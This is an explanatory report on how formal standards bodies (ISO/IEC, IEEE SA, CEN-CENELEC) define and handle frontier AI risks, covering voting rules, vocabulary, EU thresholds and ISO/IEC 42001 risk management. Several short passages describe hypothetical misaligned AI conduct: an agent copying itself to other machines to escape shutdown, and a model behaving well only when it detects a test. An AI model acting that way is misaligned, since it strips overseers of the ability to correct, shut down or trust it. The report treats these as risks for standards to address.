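# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in Formal International Standards

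## Formal standards, frontier risk and how coverage is measured

A formal standard is a document agreed by consensus among interested parties and approved by a recognised standards body. Formal standards set the size of paper and freight containers, the tests for electrical plugs and how factories run quality control. For artificial intelligence, standards bodies have written vocabularies, test methods, risk guidance and rules for how a company organises its AI work. They conceived most of these texts before general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, came to dominate the field.

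Those models could cause harm on a much larger scale than a faulty product usually does. How far formal standards address that risk depends on what a standard can contain, who votes on it and what counts as addressing a risk.

### Frontier AI and five categories of risk

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, able or nearly able to cause severe harm to public safety. GPT-4 was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is because newer models are more capable.

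A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm. One example would be skill at troubleshooting laboratory work on pathogens, if it could help amateurs overcome the mistakes that normally stop them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This would happen if an AI agent copied itself from a company's servers to machines elsewhere and kept working there after its operators tried to switch it off.

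Five categories of risk matter most for frontier AI:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, where a model gives someone real help in making or using such a weapon.
- Cyber offence, where a model finds and exploits software flaws or runs attacks beyond the attacker's own skill.
- Loss of control, as defined above.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model changes what people believe or do, by deception or by playing on their weaknesses, widely enough to cause serious damage.
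- Automated AI research, where AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that capabilities grow faster than people can check them.

The categories overlap, and automated research is dangerous largely because it could bring on the other four risks sooner. Bias, privacy and explainability matter but fall outside the list, because following a clause on biased hiring software, for example, does not involve any testing for pathogen risks.

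### The three bodies and their voters

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. ISO says SC 42 was created in 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), reports that in November 2024 the convenors of the committee's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

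Each country has one vote in SC 42. Part 1 of the Directives, revised this year (ISO/IEC, 2026), sets out the procedural rules. A national standards body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member), with a duty to vote, or as an observer, with a right to comment. At the two late ballots on a draft, every national body may vote, whatever its status. Experts draft the text in working groups. Most come from the national bodies but act in a personal capacity. An AI company therefore has no vote, but its staff can write text as experts and it can lobby its national body. The European Commission, the OECD and the Partnership on AI are among the organisations with liaison status, which lets them appoint experts to working groups but not vote.

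The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, either individuals or entities such as companies, rather than countries, vote on a given project, so an AI developer can vote directly. Interested parties who pay the fees can join the balloting group, but no single category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of it. The first ballot runs for at least 30 days, and IEEE SA can extend it by up to 60 more if fewer than 75% of the group have replied. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, final approval needs 75% of the voting members present at a meeting of the Standards Board.

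The European committee, JTC 21, drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrotechnical standards, set it up in June 2021. Its members are also national bodies. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), each should send no more than three delegates to a meeting, and votes on the final text are weighted by country. CEN's *Voting policy* requires votes on work requested by the Commission to be counted twice, first for all members and then for only the "Blue-type" members, those from the European Economic Area. If the two results differ and discussion does not settle the matter, the Blue-type members decide. This rule applies to decisions launched from 10 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). Britain's standards body, a CEN member from outside the area, can still argue and vote on such a text but cannot pass or block it against the Blue-type majority.

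Many European standards begin as international standards. The European Commission explains that, under the Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international standard or adopt it in full. In 2022, SC 42 set up a group to find JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop together. But the Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard instead.

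The last step, national adoption, also differs. ISO and IEC members may choose whether to adopt an international standard. SBS's *How are standards drafted* explains that CEN members must give each European standard the status of a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

### What consensus means

In ISO and IEC, consensus means general agreement, not unanimity. It requires the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and a process that tries to take all views into account. The committee's leadership judges whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. To qualify, the objection must have been raised at minuted meetings and maintained by an important part of the interests concerned. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it, but ISO and IEC state explicitly that this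 does not give objectors a veto. The chair can record the objection and proceed, and if consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members voting is enough to advance a revised committee draft.

Once a draft reaches a formal ballot, the vote count alone decides the outcome. An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. One country therefore cannot block an international standard by itself, but a bloc with somewhat more than a quarter of the votes can.

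The European chairs aim for unanimity, then consensus, and may use a majority decision in committee if both fail. IEEE SA relies on the make-up of the balloting group, where no interest may exceed one-third of the group, to make a vote represent agreement among everyone affected.

### Document types, "shall" and "should"

An International Standard is the full product of this process. A technical specification is for subjects still under development, or for texts that cannot yet win the support a full standard needs. It may contain requirements, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it. A technical report needs only a simple majority because it is purely informative and may not contain requirements or recommendations. A European standard can contain requirements and must be adopted nationally. It becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission has requested it. Once the EU's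 Official Journal references it, those who follow it are presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers.

The verb in a provision shows whether it is a requirement or a recommendation. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021) defines a requirement, expressed with "shall", as a set of objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformity must meet without deviation. A recommendation, expressed with "should", presents one course of action as particularly suitable, but a company that chooses another can still claim conformity. Both verbs work the same way in European standards, since CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 3* (2019) is a modified version of the ISO/IEC drafting rules.

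ISO and IEC allow only verifiable requirements in their standards. They ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they forbid drafters to specify a product's reliability when no known test could confirm it in a reasonably short time. Where possible, they also want requirements to address performance, so a standard for tables sets criteria for strength and stability and lets the maker choose the number and material of the legs. The verifiability rule limits what a standard can require on frontier risk. If a danger has no accepted test, a committee can require a developer to assess it and keep records, but cannot properly require a particular level of safety.

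### From preliminary work item to publication

The current rules took effect on 5 October 2026, the date announced in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). They set the following path for an International Standard.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee studies a subject that may not be ripe for a standard | 24 months to reach the proposal stage, or the item lapses |
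| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote on whether to start a project | 12 weeks by default |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write the text | No separate limit |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, often more than once | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote; technical changes are no longer possible | 6 weeks |
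| Publication | International Standard | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

At their default lengths, these windows add up to 44 weeks, not counting time spent drafting or answering comments. Training slides from Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, which predate the current rules, give development times ranging from nine months on the shortest path to 36 months. ISO/IEC 42001 was nearer the upper end. SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020, and the standard is dated 2023.

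ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although this limit can be extended once by up to 12 months. Time as a preliminary work item does not count towards the limit, so the rules allow a subject to spend two years in study and four more in drafting. IEEE SA gives its projects four years and can extend that limit. A first edition from ISO or IEC can stand for up to five years after publication before its review is due, although the committee may revise it sooner.

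### How a voluntary text gains force

No standard obliges anyone to follow it. The obligation comes from outside, when a law or a contract refers to the document.

Law is the most direct route. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that governments cite standards in legislation to avoid writing the technical detail themselves. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to show that it has broken the law. In procurement, a ministry or a bank can make conformity with a named standard a condition of the contract. Certification adds an auditor's confirmation that a company conforms, and in some industries large buyers have forced their suppliers to get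 it. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this pressure will be as strong for AI, because buyers of general-purpose models are spread across so many sectors. In their 50 interviews, most experts also described low take-up of international AI standards so far.

Standards may also take effect through the courts, though this is less certain. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look to standards for what careful companies do. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that judges could assume a company knew even the non-binding content of a standard and had to observe it. A recommendation worded with "should" may therefore carry more weight in court than in an audit. Conversely, if the accepted standards never mention a danger, a developer that ignored it can argue that it did everything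 the profession expected.

### Five steps of coverage

Two readers can agree on what a standard says but disagree about whether it "covers" biological misuse. One points to a clause on risks to society, while the other notes that the word "biological" never appears. A five-step scale distinguishes general wording like this from wording that names a risk. The scale is a working tool with no official standing, and its example clauses are invented.

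| Step | Coverage of the risk | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | "The organization shall record the source of each training dataset." |
| 2 | Reached only by general wording | "The organization shall identify the risks that its AI systems pose to society." |
| 3 | Named | "Risks to society include the use of a model to help make biological weapons." |
| 4 | Subject of guidance | "Before release, the organization should test whether the model helps people without laboratory training to plan work with dangerous pathogens." |
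| 5 | Subject of a requirement an auditor can check | "Before release, the organization shall run the pathogen test in Annex B, shall keep the results, and shall not release a model that scores above the limit in Annex B." |

A clause's step depends on more than its verb. The clause at step 2 contains a "shall", and an auditor can check that a list of risks exists, but a company whose list omits biological weapons may still pass. The clause "the organization shall provide adequate protection against biological misuse" names the risk but stays at step 3 because nobody can audit "adequate". A technical report that describes ways of handling a risk counts as guidance, but it can never reach step 5.

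The scale measures how directly a text deals with a risk, not how safe the result would be. The clause at step 5 would stay at that step even if the limit in Annex B were far too high.

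## How terminology standards define general-purpose and foundation models

SC 42 keeps its shared terms in one vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 22989. It gives the people who write other standards a common set of terms and imposes no duties itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, cites it as a normative reference, so an auditor must read the terms in 42001 as 22989 defines them. In June 2023, CEN approved the same text as a European standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), and standards bodies in 34 countries had until that December to adopt it.

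A committee that wants to set requirements specifically for frontier developers needs a term for what they make. ISO/IEC 22989 is the obvious place to look for one.

### General and narrow AI in the 2022 text

The 2022 ISO/IEC text defines general AI as a type of system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance", and narrow AI as "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". It abbreviates general AI as AGI, but notes that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can. Under the main definition, a chatbot that translates, drafts contracts and fixes code satisfactorily already counts as AGI.

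SC 42 did not expect the definition to apply so soon. In clause 5.2, "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI", it set aside the philosophical debate over whether a machine could truly understand anything or only manipulate symbols. It considered that debate irrelevant to practitioners and preferred to distinguish general from narrow AI. It classed the AI systems of the time as narrow and left open whether general ones would ever be feasible. ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2022, two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and four months before it released ChatGPT.

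The 2022 text has no entries for generative AI, foundation models, large language models or even "AI model". The last phrase appears in a note on datasets, but the cross-reference there leads to the entry for "model", which covers any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, a process or data, including both wind-tunnel mock-ups and GPT-4.

The lack of an entry for an AI model is awkward for work on frontier risk. A frontier developer trains one model, and other companies then build many systems on it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are most useful on the model itself, before anyone knows what those systems will be. General AI and narrow AI are both defined as types of system, so neither term refers to the model that would be tested.

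### The draft amendment on generative AI

SC 42 began work on an amendment in October 2023. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds 17 entries, among them "token", "prompt", "diffusion model" and two separate senses of "transformer". Four of them bear on general-purpose models:

- An AI model is a model used in an AI system.
- A generative AI system is an AI system whose techniques and models aim to generate new content, such as text, audio, code, video or images.
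- A foundation model is an AI model that people can use for, or that is "readily adapted to a wide range of tasks in one or more domains".
- A large language model is a machine learning model that "encodes the functioning of natural language with a large number of parameters" and supports a variety of language tasks.

The foundation model entry has two notes, neither of which sets a condition that a model has to meet. According to one, foundation models are typically built through supervised or self-supervised learning on a large amount of data. (In self-supervised learning the labels come from the data itself, for instance when a model learns to predict the next word of a text.) According to the other, the uses of a foundation model need not involve generative AI.

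The entry for large language models gives no figure for "large" or for the "significant" compute that, according to a note, they can require to train. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, therefore falls under the same entry as the strongest model of 2026. None of the 17 entries separates models by capability or potential harm. The draft adds nothing to the 2022 vocabulary's group of terms on trustworthiness.

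The draft text on alignment comes closer to frontier concerns. SC 42 proposes to add it to the end of the clause on societal impact as explanation, without a separate entry in the definitions. ISO/IEC describe AI alignment as the effort to keep a system's use and outcomes in line with human values, human expectations and "human-centric objectives". They use the term "safety alignment" for the part of that effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

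Researchers who work on loss of control usually use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, including when it has no indication that it is being monitored. The draft wording is about use and outcomes, so under it a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly is misaligned, and a content filter is probably part of safety alignment. A model that behaves well only because it has detected a test would look aligned until its behaviour changed. Because the passage is worded generally, it is at step 2 of the five-step scale for loss of control.

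### How far the amendments have got

In April 2024 SC 42 gave the project 36 months and set 26 October 2026 as the publication date, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The committee also backed a request to make the amendment free to read, which most ISO standards are not. Work at first ran ahead of plan. The committee-draft consultation was scheduled to start in late October 2025, but by then national bodies were already voting on the enquiry draft, in a ballot that ran from 25 August to 17 November 2025.

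Records of later stages are harder to find. In May 2026 the Serbian standards institute's register still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* at "close of voting", with no result. In July 2026 Slovenia's standards body issued a new national edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026). Its title refers to a December 2025 corrected version of the 2022 text and mentions no amendment. The European version of Amendment 1 is planned for 17 March 2027. If that date holds, the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford coined in 2021, will have taken more than five years to enter the European vocabulary.

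A related amendment, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), would add generative AI to ISO/IEC 23053, which describes the components of a machine-learning system. It had the same voting dates as the vocabulary draft and has the same European target. The vocabulary draft refers readers to 23053 for more detail on self-supervised learning and on generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing synthetic images and other data.

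SC 42 registered a second amendment to each standard in late October 2025, before the vote on the first pair of amendments had closed. For the vocabulary, the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, gives a start date of 26 October and names SC 42's working group on foundational standards. DIN also lists a parallel European project under JTC 21, which began that December. For 23053, ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2* shows that the project was registered on 27 October and that a working group has a draft. None of these entries gives a subject, so they are not evidence that a term for frontier models is planned.

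### Breadth and hazard in EU and US definitions

The EU's AI Act also defines general-purpose AI models by their breadth. Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, gives the rule of thumb that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as having significant generality.

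The Act also defines a class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are subject to extra duties and have no equivalent in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk that is specific to these capabilities and can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A further recital gives examples, including lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

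To make the class workable, legislators added a number. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. For a language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. The 6 arises because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training process corrects it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 3 × 10^25 operations, which is over the line. One with 8 billion parameters and the same data comes to about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the threshold.

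Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of users, and can also change the threshold by delegated act.

Training compute is a useful criterion because developers can estimate it before training starts and auditors can check it against records. But it is a crude proxy for danger. Models can also gain ability by reasoning for longer when used, which training compute does not measure. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Training with 10^25 operations put a model near the frontier in 2023 but no longer does.

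In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. Their indicative test is whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and the model can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. By the formula above, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, so the compute threshold roughly matches the recital's rule of thumb on size. A model that meets both criteria can still fall outside the definition if its abilities are narrow. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech.

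The United States came closest to putting a hazard into the definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its broad training data, its use across a wide range of contexts and its size of at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples of such tasks were substantial help to non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber attacks, and evasion of human control through deception. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quoted the criteria on breadth and size in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) but left out the clause on security risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the definition's legal basis.

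### A chat model, a protein model and an image classifier

The differences show when the definitions meet actual models. The table applies the draft ISO/IEC term and the two EU terms to three cases.

| Model | Foundation model (draft ISO/IEC 22989) | General-purpose AI model (EU) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chat model | Yes | Yes | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Protein-design model | Yes, since one domain is enough | Probably not | Out of reach unless the model is general-purpose |
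| Single-purpose image classifier | No, unless it adapts readily to other tasks | No | No |

All the definitions cover the frontier chat model, but the ISO/IEC term is too broad to distinguish it from much weaker models. The 8-billion-parameter model from the calculation above is also a foundation model and a large language model, though it may run on a laptop and offer little help to anyone planning an attack. Under EU law, both are general-purpose models, but only the larger one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

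The protein-design model is the hardest case. One example is ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained on protein data instead of everyday text, using about 10^24 operations. It can propose new protein sequences, predict their shapes and complete partial designs. Under the draft ISO/IEC wording, these are many tasks in one domain, which is enough to meet the definition.

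EU law does not settle whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. ESM3 easily meets the recital's rule of thumb on parameter count and training method. But it does not generate language, images or video in the sense of the Commission's guidelines, and a regulator could well regard protein work as too narrow for "significant generality". The guidelines are only indicative, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. If the model is not general-purpose, the Act's systemic-risk class cannot apply to it, even if it could help someone design a toxin. The US order set a separate threshold for biological models. Its general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, which ESM3 would have exceeded tenfold.

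A small image classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones is easy to categorize, but a large one is harder. A large classifier might qualify as a foundation model under the draft definition, which depends on what people could do with a model. Engineers often take a classifier trained on millions of varied photographs, replace its last layer and retrain it briefly to read X-rays or count cars. Its owner may use it for only one purpose, but others could readily adapt it to dozens. The definition's note on typical construction also includes supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier. The same classifier would not be a general-purpose model under the Commission's test, because it generates none of the listed kinds of output.

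The ISO/IEC wording "one or more domains" includes specialised models that "significant generality" tends to exclude. This makes the ISO/IEC term more useful for addressing biological misuse, because it covers protein models, but it does not distinguish models that pose this risk from harmless ones.

### What later standards can build on

A committee that wanted to write a clause at step 5 of the scale, such as a mandatory pre-release test of whether a model can help with pathogens, would first have to decide who must run the test. If it chose "foundation models", the duty would fall on a university group with a small language model as well as on OpenAI, and national bodies that speak for small companies would have good reason to vote against it. "Generative AI systems" would include a tool that draws birthday cards, while "large language models" would leave out the protein model. The terms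 "general AI" and "narrow AI" would work no better, and the vocabulary's entries on autonomy and controllability describe properties that any AI system may have.

The committee could define its own term, since ISO and IEC allow each standard to add definitions for its own use. The gap in ISO/IEC 22989 therefore makes a frontier requirement harder to write, but not impossible. The committee would have to agree on the definition, however, and two committees may define the term differently. Amendment 1 would also not apply to every existing standard at once. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of the vocabulary by date, so the new entries will apply there only once SC 42 updates the reference.

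There are signs that the available terms shape what committees work on. A proposal for international guidance on generative AI risks took its definition of generative AI from the draft amendment, so it covers any AI that generates content, regardless of how capable it is. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee agreed in October 2024 to ballot a standard on the quality of generative AI output. But the causation may run the other way, since committees tend to define what they already intend to write about, and members wanted to work on generative AI. If so, the lack of a term for frontier AI reflects low demand, and adding one would not by itself produce any requirements.

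Many standards writers would object that a vocabulary should leave hazards out. The ISO/IEC drafting rules forbid requirements in definitions, and a definition that mentions danger comes close to a judgment on the products it covers. A chemical dictionary, for example, defines chlorine by its atomic number and leaves exposure limits to safety regulations. Breadth of use is also fairly stable, while the abilities that count as dangerous change with each generation of models. A compute figure written into the vocabulary in 2022 would be out of date by now, and the current amendment shows how long a correction can take.

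This is a good argument for leaving the foundation model entry unchanged, but a weaker one for having no hazard terms at all. Safety standards have long defined "hazard" as a potential source of harm without classifying any particular machine as hazardous. SC 42 could define "dangerous capability" in the same way and leave other standards to specify which capabilities to test for and at what level. The AI Act has roughly this structure, with one term for breadth, another for risk, and the compute figure in a separate article that the Commission can update.

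In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to ballot a second part of ISO/IEC 22989, its main vocabulary, with terms for healthcare. It could add a part for frontier AI in the same way. In October 2024, the committee recorded that it had also asked its experts to plan a review of the 2022 text 18 months ahead of ISO's formal review in 2027.

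## What risk and management-system standards ask of a frontier developer

A developer can manage the risks of its models without an agreed definition of frontier AI by using ISO and IEC's general standards on risk and management, which any organisation can apply. Most of these standards are guidance, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and some frontier developers are certified as meeting them. The requirements concern how a company makes decisions, and the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

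### The risk process in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 is the general standard for managing risk in any organisation. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), offers a common approach to "any type of risk". It contains only recommendations, and ISO now lists it as due for revision.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI. SC 42 published it in February 2023, and a year later CEN adopted it unchanged as a European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024). It is also guidance only, and follows the clauses of ISO 31000 in order. For many of them, it adds only a statement that the original guidance applies.

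The ISO (2018) process begins with scope, context and criteria. The organisation decides which activities to include and sets the risk criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It should specify how much risk it may take "relative to objectives", and the criteria should reflect its own values, objectives and resources. It should consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders, but no outsider has to approve the criteria. It should keep them under review and amend them if necessary. For AI, ISO/IEC 23894 adds that the organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI systems.

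The organisation should next identify risks, whether or not it controls their source, and should consider signs of emerging risks and the limits of its own knowledge. Some of CEN-CENELEC's additions suit frontier models well: historical information about AI can be scarce, more people may be affected than the organisation first foresaw, and developers should keep up with new research. The annexes list common objectives and risk sources. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, says the risk sources include a complex environment, the level of automation, hardware problems and immature technology. It lists no dangerous capabilities, so a developer worried about pathogens would have to put them under a broad objective such as safety or security.

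In the analysis step, the organisation estimates how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. It also considers how well existing controls work and how confident it is in its estimates. ISO 31000 notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining techniques in such cases but does not prescribe any.

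Evaluation means comparing the estimate with the criteria. The possible decisions include analysing the risk further, considering treatment, reconsidering the objectives and doing "nothing further".

The last step is to treat the risk. The organisation can avoid the risk by not starting the activity or by stopping it, remove the source of the risk, or change its likelihood or consequences. It can also share the risk, for example through insurance, retain it "by informed decision", or increase it to pursue an opportunity. It should then document and monitor the remaining risk.

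### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 turns much of this process into requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records through which an organisation pursues its objectives. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that include AI, so the same clauses apply to a frontier developer and a bank with a chatbot.

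The company must set risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. Its assessment process must be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, and must cover the potential consequences for the company, individuals and societies. The company must then compare the results with its criteria, choose how to treat the risks, and have the designated management approve the risks that remain. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.

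A separate impact assessment must cover how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" affect individuals and societies. The company must consider the results in its risk assessment, so it cannot conform by looking only at its own finances.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify risk. They include defining verification and validation measures and the criteria for using them, preparing a deployment plan, and giving people a way to report concerns. The company does not have to use every control, but it must compare its own controls with the list and write a "statement of applicability" that gives reasons for including or excluding each one. Annex B offers guidance on each control. The company may adapt or replace this guidance without justifying the choice in that statement.

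None of the controls limits what a model may be able to do. Under Annex B, a developer should have "release criteria", but it writes them itself. The standard also does not require a test for any particular capability. If a developer has found its model useful to bioterrorists, it can hardly call that misuse unforeseeable, and an auditor could object if the assessment left it out. The auditor would have weaker grounds to object if the developer had never run the test.

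The company also chooses the scope of its management system. It must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and record the scope it chooses. But it can limit the scope to part of the organisation, such as a product sold to businesses, and leave out the division that trains the next model.

CEN has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published its edition as *Information technology* (2026). Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

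### Impact assessments, auditors and certificates

SC 42 has since added two companion texts, ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists both among the committee's publications in the year to September 2025, and guidance on implementing 42001 among its newer projects.

ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance on the impact assessments that 42001 requires. It covers when in a system's life to carry one out, how to do it and what to document.

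ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It makes certificates from different certifiers more comparable but gives developers no new duties.

An auditor assessing a company against 42001 works largely from records. These include the scope, the risk criteria, the results of the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and management's approval of the remaining risk. The auditor also interviews staff and samples cases to see whether the company follows its own procedures. If they require a security review before each release and the company skipped it for one release, the auditor should record a nonconformity, which the company has to correct.

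Certification means that the management system conforms to the standard within its stated scope, not that a model is safe or that the auditor would have set the same threshold for acceptable risk as the developer.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be positive or negative, so the definition covers both an unexpectedly profitable product launch and a factory fire. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty" and also notes that the effect can be positive or negative.

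ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety into their standards, defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast the two approaches and give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI, where they see protecting human life as the main aim. They also avoid the ISO 31000 term "risk treatment" because it includes options, such as insurance, that do not reduce harm.

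The difference matters most for people outside the company. Under Guide 51, a stranger's death is harm whatever it does to the developer's plans, while under ISO 31000 it counts to the extent that it affects the organisation's objectives. It counts directly if public safety is one of those objectives, but if the objectives are revenue and market share, it counts through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Those effects on the company may be small compared with the harm, especially when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model or when the damages would exceed everything the company owns.

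The two definitions also lead to different standards of acceptability. Guide 51 describes tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on society's current values. Under ISO 31000, an organisation judges risk against its own values and objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly closes this gap by requiring companies to assess consequences for individuals and societies, whatever their objectives are. It also lets each company choose its own definition of risk. A note says that the company should first adopt a vision of risk suited to its context, and gives Guide 51 as one possible source. But Guide 51 contains no numerical limit either, so a company that adopts its definition still has to set its own limit on expected deaths.

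### A worked example: help with a pathogen

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model and found that it helps novices to produce a dangerous pathogen. Both estimate that releasing it would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of a deliberate outbreak, and that such an outbreak would kill 50,000 people. The expected number of additional deaths is

0.002 × 50,000 = 100 a year

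Each company also expects the release to bring in $2 billion a year, and expects an outbreak traced to its model to cost it $20 billion. Its expected loss is therefore 0.002 × $20 billion, or $40 million a year, which is 2% of the revenue. The release looks worthwhile to a company whose only objective is profit.

Both companies follow ISO/IEC 42001, so they have to consider the deaths as well. They have set different criteria.

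| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for harm to the public | 1 expected additional death a year | 1% added yearly probability of a mass-casualty event |
| Estimate | 100 deaths | 0.2% |
| Result | 100 times over the limit | A fifth of the limit |
| Decision | Withhold the model until safeguards reduce the risk | Release the model and retain the risk |

Alder would need safeguards that cut the added probability to 1 in 50,000 a year before it could release the model. Birch could release it immediately if the designated managers approved the remaining risk and it kept the required records.

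Both decisions can conform, because each company set criteria, assessed the consequences for society, compared the results with its criteria and obtained approval. ISO 31000 lists both avoiding and retaining a risk as options. An auditor who thinks Birch's limit is reckless can't cite a numerical limit from the standard, because it doesn't contain one.

One way the auditor can challenge Birch is to question the probability estimate. If the true probability could be ten times higher or lower, the expected toll ranges from 10 to 1,000 deaths a year. Alder's decision is the same across that range, but at the upper end Birch's added probability is 2%, twice its limit. The auditor could ask how an assessment with such a wide range gives "valid" results. Birch could respond by commissioning more research or by raising its limit to 3%. ISO/IEC 42001 requires Birch to plan changes to its management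 system but does not forbid it to loosen the criteria.

Law is the other constraint. Birch's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a statute prohibited the release, Birch could not accept the risk and claim to honour that commitment, but the prohibition would come from the statute rather than the standard.

### Certificates held by frontier developers

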